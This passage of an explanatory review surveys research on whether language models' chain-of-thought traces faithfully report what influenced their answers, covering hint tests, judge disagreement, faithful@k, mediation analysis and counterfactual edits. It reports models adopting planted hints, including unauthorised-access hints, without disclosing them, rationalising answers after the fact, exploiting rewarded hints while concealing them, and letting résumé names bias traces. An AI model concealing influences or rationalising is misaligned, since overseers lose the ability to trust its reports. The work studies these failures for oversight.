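Models so rarely acknowledged the bias that Turpin and colleagues could use the fall in accuracy itself to measure unfaithfulness. A model that resisted the bias therefore looked faithful, whatever its traces contained. Once models began to mention hints more often, researchers needed a way to score those mentions.

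### The scoring rule

Let a be the model's answer to the plain question, a_h its answer to the question with the hint, and h the option that the hint points to. Only cases with a ≠ h and a_h = h are scored. The score is

verbalisation rate = (scored cases whose trace acknowledges the hint) / (all scored cases).

Suppose an experimenter writes 200 questions like the one about spiders and beetles, each with four options, and adds a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option. These counts are invented:

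| What happens when the hint is added | Questions | Traces that acknowledge the professor | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain answer was already the hinted option | 10 | 2 | No |
| The answer stays the same | 140 | 30 | No |
| The answer moves to an option nobody suggested | 10 | 0 | No |
| The answer moves to the hinted option | 40 | 14 | Yes |

The score is 14/40, or 35%. The 30 traces that mention the professor but keep the original answer do not count, nor does the model's resistance to the hint on most questions. The influence rate, which measures how often the hint worked, is 40/200, or 20%.

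The ten answers that changed to an option the hint didn't suggest show that answers also change for other reasons. Some of the 40 scored cases probably did too, and leaving out a hint that had no effect doesn't make a trace unfaithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues, whose 2025 study is described below, corrected for this by assuming that changes unrelated to the hint are spread evenly over the available options. The ten changes were spread over two options, so about five of the 40 changes to the hinted option would also be unrelated to the hint. If none of those five traces acknowledged the hint, the corrected score is 14/(40 − 5), or 40%.

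The assumption is weakest when the hint is correct. A model that got a question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without using the hint, so chance changes of answer tend to land on the hinted option. The trace then contains sound reasoning and no mention of the hint, and the test counts this as a failure to disclose it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used another check for accidental answer changes. They put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" before each question and found that 1% to 4% of answers changed. The professor hint changed 18.7% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, so few of those changes can have been accidental. But for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, inserting an answer earlier in the conversation as if the model had given it changed only 2.2% of answers, against 1.4% for the neutral phrase.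 That model's 0% verbalisation rate for this hint is therefore weak evidence about its traces.

### What changed with reasoning models

Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models and seven ordinary ones on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They took several of their seven cues from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which reused the suggested-answer bias from Turpin and colleagues. In the black-square cue, a black square marks the right answer in every worked example and a possibly wrong option in the final question. They also tried white squares, in case recent models had seen the black ones in training.

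The table gives verbalisation rates in per cent. The last column shows the highest rate among the seven ordinary models for each cue.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59 | 68 | 47 | 13 |
| Black squares | 25 | 35 | 17 | 4 |
| White squares | 22 | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 34 | 47 | 16 | 2 |
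| A wrongly labelled example | 25 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Reasoning models acknowledged most cues much more often than ordinary models did, but their rates varied so much by cue that no single figure describes a model. Chua and Evans suggest that training may have made some influences more acceptable to mention than others. A professor's opinion is easier to present as a reason for an answer than giving way to "Are you sure?"

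Reasoning models also write traces two to five times as long, so they might mention cues just because they mention more things. The scoring rule cannot detect this because it counts only answers that switched. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated precision, the share of acknowledgements that came from answers the cue had switched. For the professor cue, precision was 63% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 24% for Gemini. Even so, Gemini scored 36 on this cue on a measure that combines precision with the verbalisation rate, compared with 11 for a model that acknowledged the professor at random.

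Asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly increase how often they acknowledged the cue. Chua and Evans suspected that the difference from R1 came from training. Developers often train ordinary models on ratings of the whole response, while R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses that reached the same answer, it usually preferred the one that did not mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for rating systems that the researchers could not inspect.

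Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, some correct and some wrong, on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included opinions, visual patterns, an answer hidden in metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. They reported that, averaged over all hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

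Which model mentioned the hint more often depended on the type of hint. For the type that included unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. For potentially harmful hints as a group, the technology news site The Decoder reported 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. Traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

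Chen and colleagues then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, expecting it to report its reasoning more fully if it needed that reasoning more. The model admitted using hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, yet mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in most test settings. Chance changes in the model's answers affect this result less than the main figures, because the model followed the hint almost every time.

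### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of hint adapted from Chen and colleagues. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Five kinds added text to the prompt, and the sixth only reordered the options. The five text hints produced the 10,276 scored cases that Young used in the companion paper to compare three classifiers: the pattern matcher, the matcher backed by a panel of three judge models, and a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.

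| Model | Pattern matcher (%) | Matcher and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 93.2 | 96.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 67.6 | 75.1 | 62.8 |
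| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All cases | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Model size explained little of the variation. As judged by Claude, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B differed by almost 25 points despite having the same number of parameters. Verbalisation was lowest for hints about the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for answers obtained through unauthorised access (79.4%).

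The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice of model. On identical traces, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% with the matcher and panel but 68.3% with Claude, dropping from first to seventh of the twelve models. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The pattern matcher's figures are less certain than the others because Young's breakdown by hint type implies an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%.

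### What counts as an acknowledgement

Most of the disagreement comes from traces that mention the hint without giving it as a reason. Suppose the spider trace reads: "The professor suggests B. Let me check. A spider has six legs, so four spiders have 24. Three beetles have 18, which makes 42, so I also get B." The pattern matcher finds the mention of the professor and counts the trace as faithful. A judge that is asked whether the answer depended on the hint sees a separate calculation that happens to agree, and counts the trace as unfaithful.

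Both verdicts are defensible. A reader can see from the trace that a hint was present, which may be enough for someone looking for outside influence. But the answer changed only when the hint was added, so the trace is probably wrong to suggest that the model reached B independently, and the stricter rule flags this.

For hints that cite an expert, the matcher and panel counted 97.3% of traces as faithful, while Claude counted 53.9%. In 883 cases only the matcher and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 for these hints and 0.42 for hints about an automated grader, where traces tended either to adopt the hint openly or to ignore it.

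The design of the matcher and panel makes them lenient. Young gave the panel the same strict instructions as Claude, but the panel saw only the traces in which the matcher had found nothing, so it could add acknowledgements but not reject any that the matcher had found. The panel received at most 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while the median trace from OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens long. An acknowledgement near the end of a long trace could easily have been left out.

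Claude was the more lenient of the two on metadata hints. It took one trace's remark that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format" as an implicit reference to the hidden answer key. A reader who had not been told about the key would be unlikely to guess from that remark that it existed.

The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. Reasoning models write a trace and then a separate response for the user. Young's keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a response is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Non-reasoning models write their reasoning in the response, which may partly explain their low rates in Chua and Evans's comparison.

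### How accurate the judges are

A judge can also misapply its own standard. In their critique of the cue test, Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 switched cases by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The judge was right in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real (its precision), and it found only 31% of the real ones (its recall).

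The judge could have high accuracy but poor precision because acknowledgements were rare. The published percentages fit a sample with 16 real acknowledgements, where the judge found 5 of them and reported 9 that weren't there. A judge that always answered "no" would have been 84% accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava also tried GPT-4o, the judge that Chua and Evans had used. Its accuracy was 87% and its precision 80%, which fits 4 acknowledgements found, 1 wrongly reported and 12 missed. By these counts, GPT-4o would report a verbalisation rate of 5% and gpt-oss-20b a rate of 14%, against a true rate of 16%. Although gpt-oss-20b is less accurate, it comes closer to the true rate because the acknowledgements it wrongly reports nearly offset the ones it misses. An overall rate that looks right is therefore no evidence that the judge has classified individual traces correctly.

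The sample is small and comes from small models that seldom acknowledged the hint. A judge may do better on the traces of reasoning models, which often discuss a hint at length. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated their main analyses using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change. Young had no human labels, so we know that the three classifiers disagree but not which one is right.

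### Is DeepSeek-R1 39% faithful?

Chen and colleagues reported a verbalisation rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young reported rates of 74.8%, 91.6% and 94.8%. Chua and Evans reported 59% for the professor cue, but a simple average over their seven cues would be 25%. These studies used different hints and combined the results across hints differently. Chen and colleagues also included correct hints and adjusted for chance, while Young did neither.

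The wording of a hint can matter as much as its type. Chen and colleagues used a snippet of Python code to suggest that a grader expected a certain answer, whereas Young described the grader in plain English. Young's version of the unauthorised-access hint also told the model to use the information, while the original left the choice to the model. Young names this greater explicitness as a likely cause of the 36-point gap between 39% and 74.8%, along with a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

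Attempts to reproduce the original results have had mixed success. One replication for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them within error. In a rerun with the original hint wordings, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported. With a recent Claude model as the judge, R1's traces scored much higher for faithfulness than the original 39%, but with the older Claude 3 Opus the score was close to that figure. The choice of judge alone could therefore explain much of the difference.

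Comparisons within one study are safer, because every model gets the same hints and is scored by the same judge. Chua and Evans found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the rates of all their models by similar amounts. But Young found that changing the classifier can reverse the rankings of models, so a ten-point difference between two models may disappear with another judge. On the professor cue, Chua and Evans found rates of 59% for R1 and 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. That gap is larger than any gap between classifiers in Young's table, so it is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

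### When few answers move

The test works only if hints can sway the model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the report published with the models in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, in some settings "essentially not at all". In the Sonnet 4.5 card, published that September, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness, because its best tests relied on misbehaviour that recent models rarely showed.

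That went too far. Newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5, still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Recent GPT models follow wrong hints at least as often, and the GPT-5.6 models seldom mention the ones they follow. But the developers of many of these models release only a summary of the reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may still appear in the full trace.

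A low influence rate also leaves few cases to score. When Zaman and Srivastava gave Llama-3.3-70B 500 science questions with black squares, only 6 answers moved to the marked option. None of those 6 traces acknowledged the squares, but a single acknowledgment would have raised the rate from 0% to 17%. Harder questions would probably produce more cases, since a hint should change more answers when the model is unsure.

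Because the rule counts only answers that changed, a developer can also raise the score without changing how the model writes its traces. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a method that removes a hint when the explanation does not credit it, then has the model answer again. In the invented example, the 26 cases that did not acknowledge the hint would return to their original answers and drop out of the calculation, leaving 14 acknowledgements in 14 cases. The paper proves that the score is then exactly 1, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, at least one scored case remains, and a second model correctly identifies which explanations credit the hint. Removing the hint protects the user from a hidden influence, but the method relies on a judge that makes no mistakes, and neither of the judges that Zaman and Srivastava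 checked by hand was close to that accurate.

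## Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

The cue test treats silence about an influential hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. Anthropic explained the idea by comparing the model to a student who gets a note with the answer to an exam question. If the student credits the note, that is honest. If the student writes out other reasons, "we might have a problem". Applied to the spider question, the argument runs as follows:

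1. The professor's hint changed the answer from C to B.
2. A faithful trace reports whatever changed the answer.
3. The trace does not mention the professor.
4. Therefore the trace is unfaithful.

The first and third premises are matters of fact. Answers sometimes change by chance and judge models miss acknowledgements, but better experiments can reduce both errors. The second premise is a claim about what the word "faithful" requires.

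The exam comparison makes this premise look more obvious than it is. Students know they may not use the note, and the examiner expects them to disclose outside help. In the spider question, the user states the professor's opinion openly, and nobody asks the model where its answer came from.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues made the stronger claim that explanations "can systematically misrepresent the true reason for a model's prediction". A trace can omit the professor without misrepresenting anything if its steps did lead to the answer and nobody takes them for a full account. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) separates what a cue test establishes from what people infer from it. The test establishes that the answer was different with the hint and that the trace did not mention the hint. People infer that the model chose the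 answer first and wrote the trace to fit.

Some researchers include the second premise in their definition of faithfulness. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* calls the omission of a hint "incompleteness" and classifies it as a type of unfaithfulness. Jia and colleagues also require completeness, so by their definition a trace that omits an influential hint is unfaithful even if the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

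### Every trace leaves something out

Zaman and Srivastava challenged the second premise in December 2025 by arguing that a trace compresses the model's computation and so always leaves something out. They suggest that a trace has enough detail for practical purposes if an outside observer could use it to predict the answer. The trace with six-legged spiders meets this standard, since anyone who follows its arithmetic will predict B without knowing about the professor. They also object that the cue test gives one cause priority over all others. A trace can pass by mentioning the hint even if its other steps had nothing to do with the answer, and it can fail even if every step accurately reports what the model did. Training models to pass the test might teach them to mention planted hints but still omit the influences that matter in real use.

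The argument from compression explains why a trace must omit some causes, but not why it omits the professor's suggestion. "The professor suggests B" is shorter than any of the three steps in the spider trace, and by the first premise, the suggestion determined whether the model answered B or C. Zaman and Srivastava therefore need evidence that traces omitting such a suggestion are incomplete reports of real reasoning. Some of it comes from other tests, which classify many of these traces as faithful, and some from two experiments that Zaman and Srivastava ran themselves.

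### Sampling the same question many times

If a model leaves out the hint because it has to be selective, some of its other traces for the same question should mention it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. They chose this over asking for longer traces because models may stop early anyway, and forcing them to continue could produce unnatural text.

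For each question, let n be the number of traces that move to the hinted answer and c the number of those that acknowledge the hint. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k traces from n. Then

faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the probability that none of k randomly chosen traces acknowledges the hint. As an invented example, suppose ten traces for the spider question switch to B and two of them credit the professor. One randomly chosen trace has a 20% chance of crediting the professor. Of the 120 ways to choose three traces, 56 include neither of those two, so faithful@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. For five traces, faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

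The researchers generated 128 traces per question with three small models and kept questions for which at least 32 traces moved to the hinted answer. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b's score rose to nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models' scores rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose, except for Llama-3.2-3B's on one set of questions. The score of Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, rose with all three hints, but most with the professor hint.

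Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness. They consider the objection that faithful@k merely picks out lucky traces from a model that is only occasionally faithful. They reply that the score rises steadily with k, and that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint.

Neither point is convincing. The score cannot fall as k rises, because adding a trace never removes an acknowledgement. Different starting rates are enough to produce very different curves. On ARC-Easy, with one trace per question, the judge found acknowledgements in 17% of gemma's switched answers for the professor hint and 0.4% for the metadata hint. If every new trace had the same independent chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 traces would raise the scores to about 95% and 7%. The first curve would be steep and the second nearly flat, much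 as the researchers found.

The judge's errors can also inflate faithful@k, because one false acknowledgement among k traces is enough for a question to count as faithful. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly found acknowledgements in about 11% of the silent traces. If it made such errors independently at that rate, faithful@16 would be about 85% for a model that never acknowledged anything. The flat curves for metadata and black squares suggest that it seldom made this mistake with those hints, so its errors may be concentrated in the professor traces. Zaman and Srivastava's recheck on traces without any of the hint's words did not cover faithful@k.

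They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not a visual pattern or a line of metadata. Young's results from twelve larger models do not clearly support this. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements in 69.9% of the metadata cases, a higher share than for expert opinions. The pattern matcher and panel found them in 60.4% of the metadata cases, a much lower share than for expert opinions.

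Even a perfectly measured faithful@k would describe the range of traces the model could produce. A doctor who reads one trace won't learn about an influence that the model would have acknowledged only in another trace, which nobody generated. The method could still help someone who suspects a hidden influence and is able to run the model 16 times.

### How a hint can act through a trace that omits it

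The second experiment asks whether silent traces are post-hoc rationalisations. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, as Paul and colleagues had, but they changed only the hint and kept the question the same. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the trace that the model writes for x, and c_h the trace that it writes for x_h, which doesn't mention the hint. If p(question, trace) is the probability that the model then gives to the hinted option, the average effects are

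direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The experimenter measures the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original trace, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while supplying the trace it produced. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model gives B a probability of 0.05 on the plain spider question with its original trace. Adding the professor's hint raises this to 0.20, for a direct effect of 0.15. Removing the hint and supplying the trace with six-legged spiders raises it from 0.05 to 0.65, for an indirect effect of 0.60. Most of the hint's influence would then be available from the text alone.

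With the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and every confidence interval excluded zero. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The direct effect was usually larger with the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was usually larger with black squares. The researchers think that metadata encourages rationalisation because it gives the answer away, while the subtler squares act through the reasoning. If so, the traces that don't mention the cue are a mixture and can't all be judged the same way.

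A positive indirect effect shows that the hint changed the trace in a way that can shift the answer even without the hint, which counts against the view that the trace has no influence on the answer. But a good rationalisation would have the same effect. If a model decides on B and then invents six-legged spiders to justify it, another copy that reads this trace will probably also answer B, especially if the trace ends by naming B. The experiment therefore shows that the text can influence a model that reads it, but not whether the original model had already chosen its answer when it wrote the text.

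For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions. On average, the silent traces made the hinted answer less likely, although the model had chosen that answer when the hint was present. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the traces of reasoning models may suppress such hints, but traces that seem to count against the model's answer are hard to accept as good explanations of it.

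### Nudged reasoning

In the July 2025 forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, Bogdan and colleagues had already proposed how a hint could affect a model's answer without being mentioned in the trace. In their account, a model repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back and check as it writes. A hint makes each choice slightly more likely to favour the hinted answer. For example, a sentence supporting that answer might have a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. After many such choices, the model arrives at the hinted answer through steps that all look ordinary.

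The post also explains how a model could leave out the hint without intending to hide it. Training rewards right answers, so a trace tends to contain text that helps the model reach one, such as intermediate results, recalled facts and corrections. Writing "the professor said B" usually doesn't help. It can help when the model reconsiders its answer ("Wait, the professor suggested answer B"), and the researchers observed that models often mention the hint then.

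Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and found 40 on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence in turn, put the text before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

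Some of this rise comes from choosing only traces that ended in the wrong answer, since longer openings of those traces would lead towards that answer whatever had produced them. The gradual slope is more informative, because a single decisive error would have produced a jump. There is also more direct evidence about the hint: the word "Wait", which these models often use to begin a correction, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

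This account gives more support to the trace as a cause of the answer than as an explanation of it. In informal tests, Bogdan and colleagues asked other models to find the flaw in nudged traces. A smaller model found nothing wrong, and much stronger models often agreed with the faulty reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions on their own. However, a simple word-count classifier could tell hinted traces from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy, so nudging leaves some statistical signs.

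### Clues that a model has to work out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested whether traces are informative even when models don't admit using a clue. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR gave models questions they could not otherwise answer, along with clues to the answers, and checked whether an automated monitor could detect that a model was using a clue. When a model needed to reason in writing to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect its use.

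METR's test changes both the task and the standard. In most cue tests the hint states an answer, which a model can adopt without any written work. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum thread about Chen and colleagues' study, objected that using such hints takes almost no hidden reasoning. The commenter was more interested in whether a model could plan something difficult, such as deceiving its developers during training, without writing the plan down. METR's standard is also more lenient than one that requires verbalisation, because the trace only has to reveal the clue, and the model need not say that the clue influenced it.

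In an earlier post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted that traces are not always faithful but argued that people concluded too much from this. Nostalgebraist pointed out that other ways of explaining models have similar faithfulness problems and produce explanations less expressive than written reasoning.

METR's result implies that a model's failure to mention a simple hint is poor evidence that it can also hide complex reasoning, but it does not make traces that fail an ordinary cue test faithful. Bogdan and colleagues argue that nudges cannot support elaborate schemes, because the model would have to recognise how each sentence serves its goal without writing any reasoning about that goal. Simple influences can still do harm, however. Bogdan and colleagues accept that many small nudges could have a large effect, and imagine a government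 adviser whose hidden preference for conflict slightly biases every recommendation.

### The case for counting a decisive omission

In the November 2026 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct, simplified causal model of the computation that identifies every causally important factor and describes how these factors led to the decision. Such an explanation can be highly compressed, but it can't leave out the hint in a cue test, because the experimenter selects cases where adding the hint changed the answer.

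This is the best answer to the argument from compression. A map can leave out most of a city and still be accurate, but a map for drivers that leaves out the only bridge doesn't serve its purpose. Someone who oversees a model most needs to know what changed its decision, particularly if that influence was improper and the reasons the model did state look respectable.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish a causal trace from a faithful one. In a causal trace, the written steps correspond to activations that affect later steps and the answer. A faithful trace must also disclose the other important causes. A silent trace with a positive indirect effect might be causal in this sense but would not be faithful. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues' finding in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) is consistent with this: a trace's influence on the answer and its faithfulness do not always go together.

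Macar and colleagues' study of job applications shows the difference. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Sentences in the trace that called the candidate overqualified strongly pushed the model towards rejection. But the name affected how often the model called a candidate too senior, and whether it went on to mention the advantages of seniority. A rejected applicant who read the trace would learn a real cause of the rejection but not the discrimination behind it.

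There is also direct evidence that some traces are rationalisations. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lindsey and co-workers in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. In its trace, the model gave a cosine as 0.8 and then reached 4. Its internal activations indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to find the 0.8 it needed. A reader who accepted 0.8 would probably reach 4 without the hint, so a trace like this could have a positive indirect effect even though the model built it in reverse.

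In a brief reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues concede that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This is a reasonable position on safety, but it doesn't defend the test as a measurement. Their classification of traces is more careful. They call traces that omit a hidden shortcut "lossy, not false", and traces that rationalise a biased answer actively misleading. A cue test cannot separate the two kinds, yet they put hint cases in the misleading group. If the nudging account is right, some of those cases belong in the lossy group.

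### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

The dispute about omitted hints matters more if traces are also unfaithful when experimenters plant nothing. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested for this with ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs where both questions could have the same correct answer. They then asked each question ten times, in separate conversations.

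In one example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "No". When the researchers swapped the two places, it often reasoned that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents, and answered "No" again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "No" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

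Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards "Yes" or "No" overall, and the model had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6% across models, before the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

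These traces leave something out, and they are also inconsistent with each other. Models gave different release dates for the same film depending on the question, or changed the standard they applied. Someone who read only one of the two traces would see nothing wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as post-hoc rationalisation of an unstated preference for "Yes" or "No", and they found signs of this preference in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

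The researchers also consider a less damaging explanation, that the wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls and the trace might report those facts accurately. In the median model, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of unfaithful pairs, which faulty recall cannot explain. In another 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers consider these pairs suspicious too, because the facts change selectively in favour of the same answer, but an effect of wording on recall would produce the same pattern.

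Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistency between the two traces as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It may not even be necessary. A model could recall different dates in the two conversations and report each one as recalled. Each trace would then describe its own computation accurately but leave out the preference that affected the recall. Whether that omission makes the traces unfaithful depends, again, on the second premise.

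Their maths example is harder to explain as an omission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one example for the exponent 2, which failed, and then ruled out all larger exponents "after careful examination of the constraints". The conclusion was correct, but the trace contains no such examination, and adding a missing cause would not fix that.

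### Which part is about words

Zaman and Srivastava agree with Barez and colleagues that a trace need not report everything, that a hint can change an answer without appearing in the trace, and that such a trace may still contain steps that matter. They disagree about whether to call this kind of trace "incomplete" or "unfaithful", and no experiment can settle that. A study can avoid the problem by reporting the share of switched answers whose traces don't mention the hint.

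The disagreement about what happens inside the model is factual. When a chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the written steps may have produced the answer, or the model may have worked backwards from the hint. There is some evidence for both, but nobody has established how often each happens. Another factual question is whether models omit cues more or less at random or reliably leave out certain kinds. Faithful@k was meant to answer this, but in its present form it cannot distinguish a model that is unlikely to acknowledge a cue from one that is unable to.

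Another open question is whether models mention a cue more often when it influences them more. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement of one cue, an authority's opinion, with the cue's influence, measured by transplanting activations between runs. Across 30 traces, the correlation was almost zero (r = 0.006). Among the nine traces where the cue changed the answer, it was 0.577, but with so few cases this could be chance (p = 0.104). The paper therefore treats the question as unresolved.

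## Editing the question and comparing the explanation with what moved the answer

A hint is an edit to the input that is meant to point to one answer. Researchers can also edit the ordinary content of a question, find out which edits change the answer, and check whether the explanation reflects them. These tests also work on explanations that a model writes after its answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, call the property these tests measure explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects how the model decided. They separate it from causal faithfulness, which only text written before the answer can have, because it also requires the answer to depend on that text.

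### Inserting words that change the prediction

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced the counterfactual-edit test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* in May 2023, the same month as the first cue test. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to give a label and a one-sentence explanation. In one of their three tasks, e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

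In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the prediction, but the word does not appear in the explanation, so the explanation fails the test.

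To find such words, Atanasova and colleagues trained a second T5 model as an editor. It tried four candidate insertions at each of four positions in the input to get a label other than the original. They kept the insertions that changed the prediction and checked whether the new explanation contained any of the inserted words. As a baseline, they also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines both methods and gives the range across four ways of training the model to explain itself.

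| Task | Examples where an insertion changed the prediction (%) | Of these, explanation omits the insertion (%) | Failures among all examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 61–67 | 49–58 | 31–37 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 57–67 | 82–88 | 49–59 |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 58–63 | 74–84 | 43–52 |

The last column depends on how hard the experimenter searches. Atanasova and colleagues note that trying more positions and words could uncover more failures, and they do not present the figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about this kind of search for counterexamples.

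The researchers checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so word matching probably did not inflate the number of failures. An insertion might still act indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text, which they assumed was rare but did not test. They also accepted that an explanation can omit an inserted word such as "blue" and still report other real reasons, which raises the same dispute about completeness as the professor example.

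### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The companion test checks whether the reasons an explanation does state are sufficient for the prediction. If they are, the model should make the same prediction when it receives only those reasons.

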